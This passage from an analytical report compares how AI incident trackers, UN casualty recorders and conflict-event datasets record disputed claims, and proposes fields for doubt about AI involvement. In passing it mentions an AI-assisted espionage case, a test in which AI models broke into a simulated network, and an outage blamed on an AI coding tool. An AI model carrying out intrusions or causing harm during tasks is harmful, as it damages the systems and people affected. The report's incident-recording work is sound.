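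Entries can also become outdated when a suspicion is later confirmed. In Prososki v. Regan, the lawyer did not admit using AI until weeks after the court had struck the brief. An entry that the software wrote from the first reports would still describe the brief as potentially AI-generated.

Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about an incident often appear months or years later, so the window probably splits single incidents across several entries. Allmendinger and colleagues avoided this in their dataset by counting later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident.

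The merging step should fix some of this, since it compares each new cluster with existing entries, but it does not always work, even for entries added on the same day. On 4 December 2026, the monitor added two entries about what appears to be the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000. Both attribute the fall to fears that AI could break Bitcoin's cryptography.

The opposite error, combining separate events in one entry, can hide doubt. An OECD entry of 1 December covers both a test in Britain, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and real disruption to government services in Canada that the summary describes as "attributed to" AI-powered attacks. AI was certainly involved in the test, which harmed nobody, while the Canadian disruption did real harm but AI's role in it is an attribution. A single label cannot express this difference, whether the software merged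 the stories or found them together in a round-up article.

Some entries describe no single event that anyone could confirm or deny. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor also includes composite stories and articles about general patterns. One recent entry covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

### The OECD's disclaimers

The OECD is open about not checking the news coverage its monitor relies on. On its methodology page, it warns that the articles may contain errors or omissions and does not guarantee their accuracy. It adds that the views in the articles belong to the outlets that published them and that including an article is not an endorsement. On the front page, the OECD describes the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor", still in beta, and asks people not to report its contents as the official views of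 the OECD or its members.

Taken literally, the label means only that most of the articles in a cluster describe something that fits the definition of an incident. The layoffs entry is correct by that standard, since the press presumably did report the story. Press coverage is a defensible thing to measure, and the OECD's own research sometimes uses the data this way. For example, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes.

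The OECD states on its methodology page that the monitor aims to track "actual AI incidents and hazards" and that its sources are reputable news outlets. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that "reputable" is based on the Alexa traffic rank, which measures how many people visit a website. Popular outlets also repeat rumours from Reddit, so a high rank does not show that the incidents they report are real.

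The accuracy disclaimer also concerns other people's articles, while the OECD's own software writes the titles and summaries and chooses the labels. Each summary and explanation is tagged "AI generated", but a reader could reasonably take the word "incident" on an intergovernmental organisation's website as the organisation's finding.

Researchers who need actual incidents have to screen the monitor's entries themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues first checked whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it, which the incident label is supposed to establish. Their screening would not remove unproven accusations, because their coding rules count a harm alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation as reported. The Mayo Clinic case would therefore probably stay in.

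### A reporting framework with no field for doubt

The OECD regards the news monitor as unfinished. OECD's *AI Incidents* calls the monitor a "reality check" on the organisation's definitions and reporting framework. The framework sets out what a person or authority should state when reporting an AI incident, so it gave the OECD a chance to ask about doubt directly.

Perset and colleagues drew up a list of 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and the monitor. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others they considered essential. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type.

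None of the 29 criteria covers how certain the report is, which parts of it are disputed, or whether an investigation is under way. The criteria started from what existing databases record, which made this omission likely, since neither the AI Incident Database nor the monitor has such a field.

Two of the mandatory criteria would still help. One requires submitters to state their connection to the incident, such as working for the system's developer or having been affected by the incident, so a reader could see whether an account came from the accused or the accuser. The other requires them to attach supporting material. Submitters could include a denial under "additional information", an optional free-text field.

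The question about the AI system's role could make disputes even harder to see. Submitters choose from direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, failure to comply with the law, and "other". There is no option for a role that nobody has established. Submitters can choose several answers, because an incident may have several causes. In the Kiro case, the Financial Times's sources might choose "direct cause", while Amazon would choose "human error", which explicitly includes incorrect system configuration. If the OECD combined their reports, the entry would show both answers, as if the two sides agreed that the incident had two causes.

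The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the framework as non-binding, and Perset and colleagues expect other reporting systems to adapt it. A national regulator could therefore add a field for disputed facts without waiting for the OECD.

The OECD has yet to put the framework into practice on the monitor. In the March 2025 paper, Perset and colleagues wrote that the public would be able to submit new reports or add to existing ones, which would let an accused company add its denial. In early December 2026, the OECD still described open submissions as "currently being developed". It listed adding court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities among its "next steps". Until it takes those steps, the Mayo Clinic entry will probably keep the label it received in the week of the lawsuit, whatever the court decides.

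## Admitting only cases that meet a standard of proof: UN casualty recording and Iraq Body Count

An anonymous Reddit post about layoffs entered the OECD monitor as an incident because news outlets had repeated it. Recorders who apply a standard of proof would have kept it out of their figures. The UN human rights office counts a death only after corroborating it. Iraq Body Count, which has recorded civilian deaths in Iraq since 2003, normally requires two independent sources.

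### Why recorders turn cases away

A recorder who publishes a wartime death usually accuses somebody of causing it, and the accused will look for mistakes. *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), the UN human rights office's manual, describes how monitors use their figures. In Yemen they send each party a written account of the incidents attributed to it. In Afghanistan they took their findings to the warring parties, including the Taliban, which led to revised "no-strike lists". In Iraq, the US-led Coalition investigated an incident after receiving information about it, and applied the lessons in the battle for Mosul. A commander who can show that two of the reported incidents never happened has an excuse to ignore the others.

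Casualty recorders also owe accuracy to the dead and the accused. A family may later rely on a death record to seek reparations, so a wrong name or date can hurt their claim. A record normally names an alleged perpetrator, so OHCHR states that recording a casualty does not necessarily mean that anyone broke international law.

A strict standard of proof protects a casualty count from accusations of exaggeration but exposes it to accusations of undercounting. By 5 April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine had recorded 1,563 civilian deaths, while the authorities in Mariupol estimated 5,000 in that city alone. Uladzimir Shcherbau, who led the mission's casualty unit, told Airwars, which also records casualties, that critics were calling the UN's figures irrelevant because the real toll was higher. Other commentators cited the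 low figures to play down the invasion.

### How a death gets into the UN's figures

UN monitors apply two tests, the first of which concerns sources. OHCHR distinguishes primary sources, who have direct knowledge of an event, from secondary sources, who heard about it from others. Victims, eyewitnesses, perpetrators who claim responsibility and official documents such as post-mortem reports are primary. Relatives, lawyers, news media and campaign groups are usually secondary. A monitor should normally confirm each piece of information with two additional independent and reliable sources. If the first source is primary and reliable, one more may be enough, such as the monitor's own observation of injuries that match the account. In exceptional cases, a single detailed account is enough if it fits what is known about the incident and the pattern of similar ones.

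The hardest requirement of this test is that sources be independent. OHCHR warns against "circular reporting", in which several reports trace back to one source, such as a news agency whose story many outlets carry. The OECD monitor would count each of those articles separately, whereas a UN monitor would treat all retellings of the Financial Times's story about Kiro as a single source.

Monitors do not exclude a source for taking sides, since nearly everyone in a war zone has some affiliation. They ask how the source got the information and why they are sharing it, then look for people with different loyalties. In polarised settings, OHCHR suggests combining accounts from a victim, a police officer and a medical officer. Shcherbau said some Ukrainian authorities were consistently reliable while others offered plausible assumptions, which "do not get additional credibility simply because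 they are made by an official".

The second test is the standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as met when the verified information would give an "ordinarily prudent observer" reasonable grounds to think that events happened as reported. This is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Because the definition is nearly circular, whether a case is admitted depends mostly on the rules on sources. In UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights Office on recording civilian casualties*, a UN human rights official said that monitors verify each aspect of an incident, so one part of a report can pass while another fails.

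Shcherbau illustrated this with an airstrike on Kyiv. The city council announces that 20 people have died at an aid centre but does not say whether they were civilians. Video then shows a handful of bodies in what looks like civilian clothing, residents describe the attack in local chat groups, and military reports confirm heavy shelling of the city. The mission would record five deaths, the number it has grounds to believe. If an official said only that there were "a lot" of casualties in a town, the mission would record none until it understood the specific incident.

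Monitors also need a rule for people whose status is unclear. In 2022 the Ukraine mission left out anyone who might have been taking part in the fighting, and even civilians who regularly brought food to a military unit. OHCHR also allows the opposite presumption, such as treating people killed in a market as civilians unless there is information to the contrary. Two recorders could apply the same standard of proof to the same deaths and reach different totals, so OHCHR insists that recorders state their presumptions.

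The Ukraine mission calls a case that has not yet met the standard a "yellow case". Staff keep it on file and reassess it as evidence arrives. If somebody posts a photograph of named graves in a recaptured town, staff check the names against their records. Shcherbau said some cases might stay pending for months or years and others might be resolved the next day.

### Two sources and a range

Iraq Body Count works mainly from published material: news reports, figures from hospitals and morgues, reports by non-governmental organisations and official records. For each incident, its staff collect every distinct report they can find and require at least two independent sources, except for a small minority of entries tagged "Provisional". In a paper for an expert group that the World Health Organization convened in 2007, Iraq Body Count presented the two-source rule as its way of dealing with certainty.

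When sources disagree about the number of dead and nobody can reconcile them, Iraq Body Count publishes a range. According to the project, the maximum is the highest number that at least two independent sources have published, and the minimum is the lowest number that two of its sources have published. If five independent outlets reported 8, 8, 12, 12 and 30 deaths from one bombing, the entry would give a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 12. The report of 30 would not change the range until a second source supported it.

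The minimum can be zero if two sources explicitly state that nobody died. This is a good way to treat a denial, because it lowers the bottom of the range without removing the incident or changing the maximum. Silence from the accused has no effect. One weakness is that the rule for the minimum does not repeat the requirement that the two sources be independent, so two newspapers quoting the same army spokesman could perhaps reduce it to zero.

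Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* describes other ways recorders settle conflicting accounts. Some publish a range, some prefer certain types of source, and some adopt the view that the most sources support. Like the OECD's article count, this last method can count the same account several times unless the recorder first removes repeats.

A range shows how far sources disagree about a number, but not why. A range of 0 to 12 could mean that an army denies killing anyone or that early reports confused two bombings. Readers can look into the reason to some extent, because Iraq Body Count publishes selected media sources with each incident, along with the date, place, target and weapons where it has them.

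### What recorders should tell their readers

Casualty recorders have also agreed on rules of conduct that apply whatever standard of proof they choose. The Standards for Casualty Recording came out of several years of consultation among recorders, with participants from the International Committee of the Red Cross, UN bodies and Human Rights Watch. According to Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording*, the first edition appeared in November 2016 and contains 58 standards under five themes, including methodology, security and publication. The organisation, then called Every Casualty Worldwide, issued Version 1.01 in 2020 as *Standards for Casualty Recording*.

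Each standard is either a "must" or a "should". Recorders must be open about their mission and motives and publish information about their methodology. They should disclose political or other affiliations that might make them less inclusive. An extract in Every Casualty Counts' *Consistency in casualty recording* recommends putting all procedures into a codebook, which a recorder can also share with the public. A recorder may change its method but should always indicate the change. Readers of the AI Incident Database need to be told of such changes to know that the rise in hedged titles reflects a change in editing.

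Even experienced recorders fall short of the standards for casualty recording. *Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (Brealey, 2020) assessed four organisations, including Airwars and Nigeria Watch. All four were open about their mission, but only two fully met the requirement to publish their methodology. Of all the standards, 26% were met by all four organisations and 5% by none. Conformance across the field is probably lower, since all four belonged to Every Casualty's own network and already knew the standards.

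In its guidance, OHCHR asks casualty recorders to log any information they receive, even if it does not yet meet the standard of proof, and to set out internally what happens to it. Published reports must define their terms, describe the method and add caveats where needed. They should also explain the weaknesses of the data as far as possible. OHCHR expects figures to change as investigations continue. Iraq Body Count keeps all past entries under review and changes them when new information appears.

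### Deaths that monitors cannot reach

The main objection to a standard of proof is that it excludes cases unevenly. Monitors verify the most deaths where they can travel and people can talk, so places with the least documentation may look the safest.

The UN's figures for Ukraine are minimum counts. UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), the monthly report published on 16 November, gives at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October. The mission verified 2,957 deaths from January to October, up from 2,127 in the same months of 2025. The total since February 2022 is almost 18,000, according to a UN News story, Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). In February 2024, when the total was 10,582, the mission stressed that the real number was "likely to be significantly higher", according to Kyiv Independent's *UN records over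 10,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine since February 2022*.

Only 12 of October's 372 verified deaths, or about 3%, were in territory that Russia occupies. Russian authorities announced at least 90 deaths there in the same month. If the announcements were true and all 90 were civilians, the occupied areas' share would be 20%. The true share is probably in between, since Russia has reasons to inflate the number, the 90 may include soldiers, and deaths on the Ukrainian-held side are also awaiting verification. Still, readers could be badly misled if they relied on the verified figures to judge where civilians die.

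OHCHR attributes the gap to limited access. Russia has not let its monitors into occupied territory despite repeated requests, and many residents are afraid to talk by phone in case someone is listening. Similar limits apply inside Russia, where the authorities reported 146 civilian deaths from Ukrainian attacks between June and November 2025. OHCHR identified some of the dead but could not verify how they died.

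Monitors had verified well under half of the reported deaths in Gaza. In November 2024, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the UN office had verified around 10,000 of more than 34,500 deaths reported in the first six months of the war, using at least three sources for each. KSL's *Gaza women, children are nearly 70% of 8,119 verified war dead*, a Reuters story, gave a lower verified figure, alongside a toll of more than 43,000 over 13 months. The UN had repeatedly called the health authorities' figures reliable, so a death could be missing from the verified total even though the UN broadly trusted the list it appeared on.

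The verified dead may also differ from the rest. Dawn reports that about 80% of them died in attacks on homes or similar buildings. Relatives and neighbours can often name the people who lived in a building, so those deaths may be easier to corroborate than the death of a man alone on a road. The verified cases alone are not enough to determine how much of the 80% reflects where people were killed and how much reflects the verification method.

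Strict identification rules can make this worse. In Syria, the UN office counted a killing only if it had the date, the place and the victim's first name, family name and father's name. It eventually stopped trying to produce casualty data there because reliable information was too hard to get. OHCHR's 2019 guidance recommends including unidentified victims once monitors have verified the other facts, and notes that leaving them out can skew the data, for example if most of the unidentified are women and children.

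Iraq Body Count has faced a similar objection because its database cannot include unreported deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Difficulties Counting Iraq's War Dead* described the project's early total of about 62,000 as a low-ball estimate for this reason.

### What a pending file can and cannot repair

Defenders of the threshold can reply that a case below it stays in the pending file and enters the count when the evidence arrives. On 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered to receive aid. Two weeks later, Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, with four people missing. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported in *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) that it had confirmed "dozens" of the dead as civilians and was still checking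 the rest. The reply is strong in this case because monitors can reach the area, the victims' names are known, and the verified figure will probably rise within months.

Keeping a case pending works less well for occupied territory, because it helps only if monitors can get new evidence. A case they cannot investigate may stay yellow (pending) for as long as the occupation lasts, so it is closer to unverifiable than to unconfirmed.

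Readers of the published total also cannot see the cases kept in a private file. The mission partly solves this by printing the unverified claim beside its own number, as it did with the 90 deaths that Russia announced. OHCHR similarly suggests that recorders covering areas under an "information lock-down" may publish what they have with caveats. Iraq Body Count shows some doubtful cases in the database itself, tagged as provisional. Recorders can also use statistical methods to estimate the deaths they have missed, but those estimates do not refer to individual people.

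*Towards the Recording of Every Casualty*, a study of 40 casualty recorders by the Oxford Research Group, concluded that recording to a lower standard of proof is still useful. A partial record may be too weak for a court but still show aid workers where people are dying.

### What an AI tracker would lose

An AI incident tracker that copied the UN's method would need investigators. In the six months to the end of November 2025, the UN's Ukraine mission made 185 field visits and interviewed 1,830 victims, witnesses and others, whereas the AI Incident Database has two editors. Iraq Body Count's method is more realistic because it works from published reports, although editors would have to trace each report to its origin before counting it.

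AI involvement would be harder to establish than a link to a war. UN monitors must connect each death to the conflict, and OHCHR lists the place, the time, the victim's background, the perpetrator's identity and the cause of death as evidence they can use. In a town under shelling, the place and the wounds will often be enough. A suicide or a fraudulent phone call has no comparable features that show AI was involved.

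The table applies a UN-style threshold to cases from both AI trackers and to State v. Smith, the Nebraska appeal in which the lawyer denied using AI. It assumes that a tracker using this threshold would require reasonable grounds to believe both that the harm occurred and that the AI system played a part in it.

| Case | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on Character.AI in Italy | Admitted | A regulator's finding, which other sources could confirm |
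| Prososki v. Regan, before the admission | Borderline | Invented cases fit a known pattern, but the lawyer denied using AI |
| Prososki v. Regan, after the admission | Admitted | The lawyer's own account agrees with the other side's |
| Kiro outage | Pending | Both sides accept that engineers used the tool, but not that it caused the outage |
| Texas user's suicide after using ChatGPT | Pending | The chatbot's contribution to the death is an allegation |
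| State v. Smith | Pending | Nobody has established where the false citations came from |
| Layoffs described on Reddit | Pending, probably for good | No identifiable company or witness |

The tracker would be better off without the Reddit case, but removing the suicide from the published list would be a significant loss, because that record is useful as an early warning. Many scam records would also drop out, since they rest on someone's impression that a voice or video was synthetic.

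If an AI incident database admitted only cases that met a standard of proof, those cases would come disproportionately from organisations that admit their failures and from courts and regulators that publish their findings. In Ukraine, Russia's refusal of access hides deaths that Russia wants the world to know about. But with AI, the accused company often holds the logs, and it would benefit from keeping them private, because its case could stay pending indefinitely instead of appearing in the database with "allegedly" beside the company's name.

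The tracker would also need a published presumption for recurring types of case, like the UN's rule for people killed in a market. It might treat invented legal citations as AI-generated unless evidence shows otherwise, as Axis Intelligence seems to have done in State v. Smith. The presumption would often be right, but a lawyer who says she made the mistake herself would have to provide evidence for it.

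Most of these losses come from applying the threshold to AI involvement. UN monitors can count a death without naming the victim or identifying the perpetrator. An AI tracker could likewise require good evidence that the harm happened and leave the system's role open. It would then include the suicide but still exclude the Reddit layoffs. It would also exclude Amazon's alleged second outage, unless someone other than the newspaper's sources confirmed it. But it would admit State v. Smith as a defective court filing, so it would need a separate field showing that nobody has established any use of AI.

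## Coding doubt in separate fields: conflict-event datasets

Conflict-event datasets already have separate fields for uncertainty. Coders enter a contested attack once and record how sure they are of the date, place, death toll and perpetrator, each in its own column. Users then decide which doubts matter and filter the rows accordingly.

In an invented example, a bomb explodes in the market of Selmira, a town in a country with two rebel groups, the Northern Front and the Valley Army. The national news agency, quoting the police, reports 6 dead and blames the Northern Front. A local radio station, quoting residents, reports 14 dead and blames the Valley Army. Both reports come out the same evening, and neither group comments.

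When two accounts of an incident conflict, an editor at the AI Incident Database would put "reportedly" in the title and describe both accounts below it. Coders for the Global Terrorism Database, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and ACLED have to record such accounts as numbers and categories.

### Include first, filter later

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles the Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Scholars and officials disagree about what terrorism is, so START chose to "err on the side of inclusiveness" and let users filter the list by their own definition. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), which covers attacks up to June 2020, describes the fields for doing this.

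To enter the database, an attack must be intentional, involve violence or the threat of it, and be carried out by someone other than a state. It must also meet at least two of three further criteria: a political, economic, religious or social goal; an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to a wider audience; and a target or method outside legitimate warfare. Coders record these three in separate columns, so a user who thinks the first is essential to terrorism can remove the attacks that don't meet it.

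If a coder sees "a strong possibility, but not certainty" that an attack qualifies as terrorism, the coder includes it and marks "yes" under "Doubt Terrorism Proper?". The coder then picks the most likely alternative from five: insurgency, another type of crime, conflict between or within groups, lack of intent, or the work of a state. START gives users who object to a particular case the same advice, to restrict the data.

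The doubt field, however, mixes two problems. Sometimes the facts are clear but the category is not, as when guerrillas attack a police post. At other times the sources are too thin or contradictory to establish what happened. A user who removes every doubtful row loses both kinds of case, and the alternative category only partly separates them.

Coders can name up to three perpetrator groups and mark each one as suspected if the attribution rests on speculation or a dubious claim. They also record whether a group claimed responsibility, how it did so (by letter, phone call or video, for example), and whether several groups made competing claims. When an entry names two groups, they may have attacked together, both claimed the attack, or been accused by different people. The competing-claims field identifies attacks that several groups each claimed, but not those where the accusers disagree.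 START has no field for denials. It dropped an earlier field for whether a claim of responsibility was confirmed because the definition was unclear and coders applied it inconsistently.

Even this inclusive database requires at least one independent source that START rates as highly valid for each attack, and START acknowledges that it records attacks conservatively where such sources are scarce. The UN has a more severe form of this problem in occupied Ukraine. START also waits some time after events to collect its data, partly because early reports sometimes name the wrong attackers.

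### Ranges and precision codes at Uppsala

The Uppsala program's main event dataset covers deadly organised violence from 1989 to 2025. An event enters if an organised group or a government used armed force and killed at least one person at a specific place and time. As Högbladh (2026) explains in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, coders give each event three death estimates:

- low, the most conservative figure in the sources
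- best, the most reliable figure
- high, the highest figure that the coder considers reliable

Iraq Body Count also publishes a range, but it requires two sources for each end. Uppsala relies more on its coders' judgement, and they try to keep unreasonable claims out of the high estimate. If an army claimed to have killed 300 rebels in a skirmish, that number might be left out. The true toll can also lie outside the range. According to *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2026), which draws on a survey of Uppsala's coders, such data probably contain bias and uncertainty of unknown extent.

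Places and dates have numerical precision codes. For places, 1 means an exact town or village, 2 means within about 25 kilometres of one, 3 a district, 4 a province, 5 a looser area or a feature such as a river, 6 only the country, and 7 the sea or air. Date codes run from 1 for an exact day to 5 for an event that coders can date only to a period longer than a month.

If sources put the same event in different districts, coders assign it to the province. This handles the disagreement well, because the record contains only what the sources agree on. But the event then has the same code as one for which no source named a district, so users cannot tell conflicting reports from vague ones.

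In another field, event clarity, coders enter 1 if the source describes one identifiable incident and 2 if it gives only a total, such as 29 deaths in several clashes over six days. When they later identify some of the individual clashes, they subtract those deaths from the total to avoid counting them twice. Despite its name, the field does not measure how certain the event is or whether the report is true. It replaced a field called "event type", which had confused users.

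### Events whose actors are unclear

Uppsala handles most unclear perpetrators in a provisional monthly dataset of events that will probably qualify for the annual release once coders know more. Högbladh's *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (2026) lists a status of "Clear" and seven warnings. One warning, "Check Dyad", means coders know the type of violence but not which pair of opponents was involved, though they can still assign the event to the most probable pair. When coders have no credible information about an actor's identity, they use a placeholder code containing the country's number.

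The other warnings concern the type of violence, the issue the two sides are fighting over, a vague or biased source, the number of deaths, the location, and a possible duplicate. Each event shows only the warning that Uppsala ranks as most serious. An event marked "Check Dyad" may therefore also have a doubtful death toll that the status column does not show.

Coders then search specialised sources and sometimes ask regional experts. In the annual release, every event has the status "Clear". Events that still do not meet the definition are left out, but researchers can look for them by comparing the monthly files with the annual one.

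The annual data still record some uncertainty in the death estimates. Högbladh explains that an event may have low and best estimates of 0 and a high estimate above 0. In such cases, the reporting supports at least one death, but the source may be biased, or there may be a small unresolved question about who was responsible. Without this explanation, a reader would probably think that some sources reported no deaths.

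### ACLED's single figure and its later corrections

ACLED publishes new data every week and includes protests and nonfatal violence. It gives each event one fatality figure. If sources disagree, coders enter the lowest number until a more reliable or better corroborated one appears. They convert vague words by rule, so "dozens" becomes 12 and "hundreds" becomes 100, while "several" becomes 3 or 10 depending on the scale of the attack.

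ACLED's coders enter 0 fatalities when the sources do not mention deaths or leave it unclear whether anyone died, so a zero does not always mean that nobody died. ACLED tries to mention disputes over the toll in a free-text notes column, which is harder to filter than a coded field. The fatality column also does not show which side the dead belonged to because, according to ACLED's *FAQs*, most reports do not consistently give that detail.

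ACLED does not verify death tolls independently, and it warns that fatality numbers are typically the least accurate part of conflict reporting. Recording a low figure is safer than recording a high one when armed groups exaggerate, but it biases every disputed toll downward. ACLED's *Methodology* includes a note on why its figures for Sudan are lower than other estimates.

When nobody knows who carried out an attack, ACLED's coders enter "Unidentified Armed Group" with the country's name. ACLED classifies these groups as political militias, arguing that many hide their identity on purpose and that elites can use them under cover of anonymity. The classification may often be right, but it treats missing information as a finding about the type of attacker. Anyone who counts militia attacks without removing the unidentified groups will also count some attacks by rebels or soldiers.

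ACLED's records also change after publication. Coders raise or lower death tolls and correct other details when better information appears, sometimes years later, while the event's identifier stays the same. ACLED's *Knowledge Base* includes a running log of changes to the dataset. The OECD monitor, by contrast, writes each summary once. Because ACLED keeps correcting its data, two researchers who download it in different months may get different results from the same query. Uppsala avoids this by numbering its annual versions and asking users to cite the one they used.

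### The Selmira bombing under three codebooks

The table assumes that all three projects accept both news outlets as reliable and that no further reports appear.

| | Global Terrorism Database | Uppsala | ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 6 | Low 6, high 14, with the best estimate up to the coder | 6 |
| Perpetrator | Northern Front and Valley Army, both marked as suspected | One group, whichever seems more probable | Probably "Unidentified Armed Group" |
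| Place and date | Exact town and day | Precision 1 for both | Precision 1 for both |
| Other signs of doubt | Doubt that it was terrorism: no. Competing claims: not applicable | "Check Dyad" in the monthly release, "Clear" in the annual one | None |
| What is left for text | The toll of 14 | The original sources and headlines | The toll of 14 and the two accusations |

The Global Terrorism Database records both accused groups but only one death toll. Its coders normally use the most recent source. When several sources appear at about the same time, they use the figure most of them give, or the lowest if there is no majority. In this case, the result is a death toll of 6. If the radio station had broadcast its story two days later, the same evidence would probably have led to a toll of 14.

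The doubt field is "no" because a market bombing by either rebel group would be terrorism. A user who removed every row with doubt in that field would keep the Selmira row, even though the sources disagree about who carried out the bombing and how many people died. If the residents had accused the army instead, the coder would probably have entered "yes", with the state as the alternative.

Uppsala records both death tolls but only one accused group, and that choice can affect whether the bombing appears in its annual dataset. The dataset includes a perpetrator's attacks on civilians only if that perpetrator has killed at least 25 civilians in some calendar year. If the Northern Front has reached that level and the Valley Army never has, attributing the bombing to the Valley Army excludes it.

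Coders who remained slightly unsure which group was responsible could instead enter 0, 0 and 14. That doubt would then remove the Selmira deaths from any total of the best estimates, although both sources agree that at least six people died.

ACLED's entry is fair to both groups because its perpetrator column names neither. But the column would be the same if nobody had any idea who planted the bomb, although there are two named suspects. Listing both as joint perpetrators would suggest that they had worked together. A researcher studying either group's attacks would miss this one unless they also read the notes.

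None of the three datasets records which death toll came with which accusation. The police gave the lower toll and blamed the Northern Front, while residents gave the higher one and blamed the Valley Army. A researcher who suspected the police of playing down attacks would need to know who gave each toll and whom they blamed. Uppsala has a field for the person or organisation that first gave the information, such as "police" or "eyewitnesses", but it does not show who gave which number.

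### One row for each report

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Cook and Weidmann (2019) argue that information is lost when a dataset merges conflicting reports into one event record. Researchers can no longer test whether a different way of merging would have changed their results. They also lose the variation between reports, which can help them estimate how much error the data contain. Cook and Weidmann therefore recommend that datasets supply one row per report and that researchers analyse those rows directly.

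The Selmira case would have two rows, one listing 6 deaths and the Northern Front, the other 14 deaths and the Valley Army. A researcher could use the lowest toll, the highest or the average of 10, and see whether the choice changed the results. With hundreds of such pairs, the researcher could also check whether the police regularly gave lower tolls than residents, and adjust for it.

Cook and Weidmann first tested the idea on simulated data, where the researcher sets the true events and can therefore measure each method's error. They examined merged events both as the outcome a study tries to explain and as a factor that explains something else. They then analysed real reports from the Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database, which covers protests. Using the reports directly improved the analysis in both the simulations and the real data.

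The simulations are stronger evidence than the real protest data that report-level data give more accurate answers, because the true figures for real protests are unknown. However, this evidence covers only the kinds of error that the simulations include. Whatever the size of the gain, there is still a reason to keep the reports, since researchers can merge them later but cannot recover them from a merged figure alone.

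Van Baalen and Höglund's *eventreport* package (2026) makes it easy to merge the same reports under different rules and compare the results. It comes with reports of election violence in Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya. One function, *aggregate_maverick_rep*, gives each event the most common value among its reports, which is nearly the rule the OECD monitor uses to label its entries. If the OECD released the label of each article, users could apply other rules, such as giving a court ruling more weight than a news story.

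Report-level data have limits too. Cook et al. (2017) note that combining several sources reduces underreporting without eliminating it. Keeping the sources separate has the same limit, since an event that nobody reported has no rows. Copied stories would also get a row each, so a dataset needs a field for the original source to show that they are one piece of evidence.

The AI Incident Database already attaches the reports to each record, but its editors do not code the claims in each report. Three fields per report would be enough to start with: who originally made the claim, whether the report describes AI involvement as a fact or an allegation, and whether it includes a denial.

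### Fields that an AI tracker could borrow

Some fields from the conflict datasets would work in an AI tracker almost unchanged, while others would need new definitions.

| Conflict field | Version for an AI tracker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date precision | Unchanged | The Kiro outage took place between 10 and 20 December 2025, under Uppsala's rule for the "middle" of a month |
| Event clarity | Unchanged | The OECD entry on AI-enabled fraud across Brazil is a total, not a single event |
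| Original source | Unchanged | The Financial Times, The Decoder and Engadget all relied on the same four people for the Kiro story |
| Low, best and high deaths | A range for any harm that people can count | Amazon's AI tools were involved in at least one outage and at most two |
| Suspected perpetrator | A separate marker for each developer and deployer | Anthropic made Claude Code, but a Chinese state-linked group is only the suspected operator in the espionage case |
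| Claim of responsibility | The accused party's response: admits, denies or has not commented | The lawyer in Prososki v. Regan denied using AI and later admitted it |
| Doubt that it was terrorism | Two fields: whether anyone used AI, and whether it made a difference | In State v. Smith, whether anyone used AI is unknown |

The marker for suspected parties could replace the blanket "alleged" in the AI Incident Database. Marking each name separately could show readers that the identity of the robot's maker in the Xinjiang case is only probable, while that of Claude Code's developer is certain.

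The responsibility fields need the most obvious change. Armed groups sometimes compete to claim an attack, but companies accused of causing harm with AI usually deny it or keep quiet, so an AI tracker should record denials. It could also adapt the field for how a group made its claim to show how a company made its denial, because a denial in a sworn court document, where lying has penalties, deserves more weight than one in a press statement.

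The conflict datasets have no exact counterpart to the question "Was AI used?" An unknown attacker is easy to code because a market bombing must have had an attacker. "Unidentified AI system" would work the same way if a company admitted using a chatbot but would not name it. It would not work for State v. Smith, because people also write false citations without any software.

The closest match is the Global Terrorism Database's doubt field, which also concerns whether a case belongs in the database. But whether an attack was terrorism often depends on the definition as well as the facts, whereas a lawyer's use of a chatbot is a question of fact, even if outsiders cannot answer it. An AI tracker would also have doubts about definitions, such as whether a simple automated filter counts as AI, and it should record those separately from doubts about the facts.

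A tracker should also record the use of AI separately from its effect. With only one field for AI involvement, it would have to code the Kiro outage as doubtful and would lose the undisputed fact that engineers used the tool.

Each question needs at least four possible answers: yes, no, disputed and unknown. START codes a criterion as zero both when an attack fails it and when nothing indicates that the attack meets it. An AI tracker that did the same would give one code to cases where investigators had ruled out AI and cases that nobody had examined.

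START's list of alternative explanations is also worth copying. For an AI tracker, the options might be human error, deliberate human fabrication, an ordinary software fault, and genuine material mistaken for a fake. The coder would choose human error in State v. Smith and record Amazon's explanation, misconfigured access, in the Kiro case. This would show readers what the accused party, or a sceptic, thinks happened instead.

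All this coding requires staff. START has six teams, each with a full-time leader and three to six student interns. Högbladh describes Uppsala's coders as full-time, long-term employees who meet at least once a week to settle inconsistencies. The AI Incident Database has two editors, so it would do better to start with just four fields: whether anyone used AI, whether it made a difference, how the accused party responded, and who originally made the claim.

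Coding older records would be the larger job. When START applied its doubt field to attacks from before 1998, it coded the ones it could and left many as unknown for lack of information. It uses a separate value, -9, where nobody collected the answer. An AI tracker could add its new fields in the same way, marking old records "not yet coded" until an editor had looked at them.

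## Grading every claim by its evidence: Airwars and graded AI records

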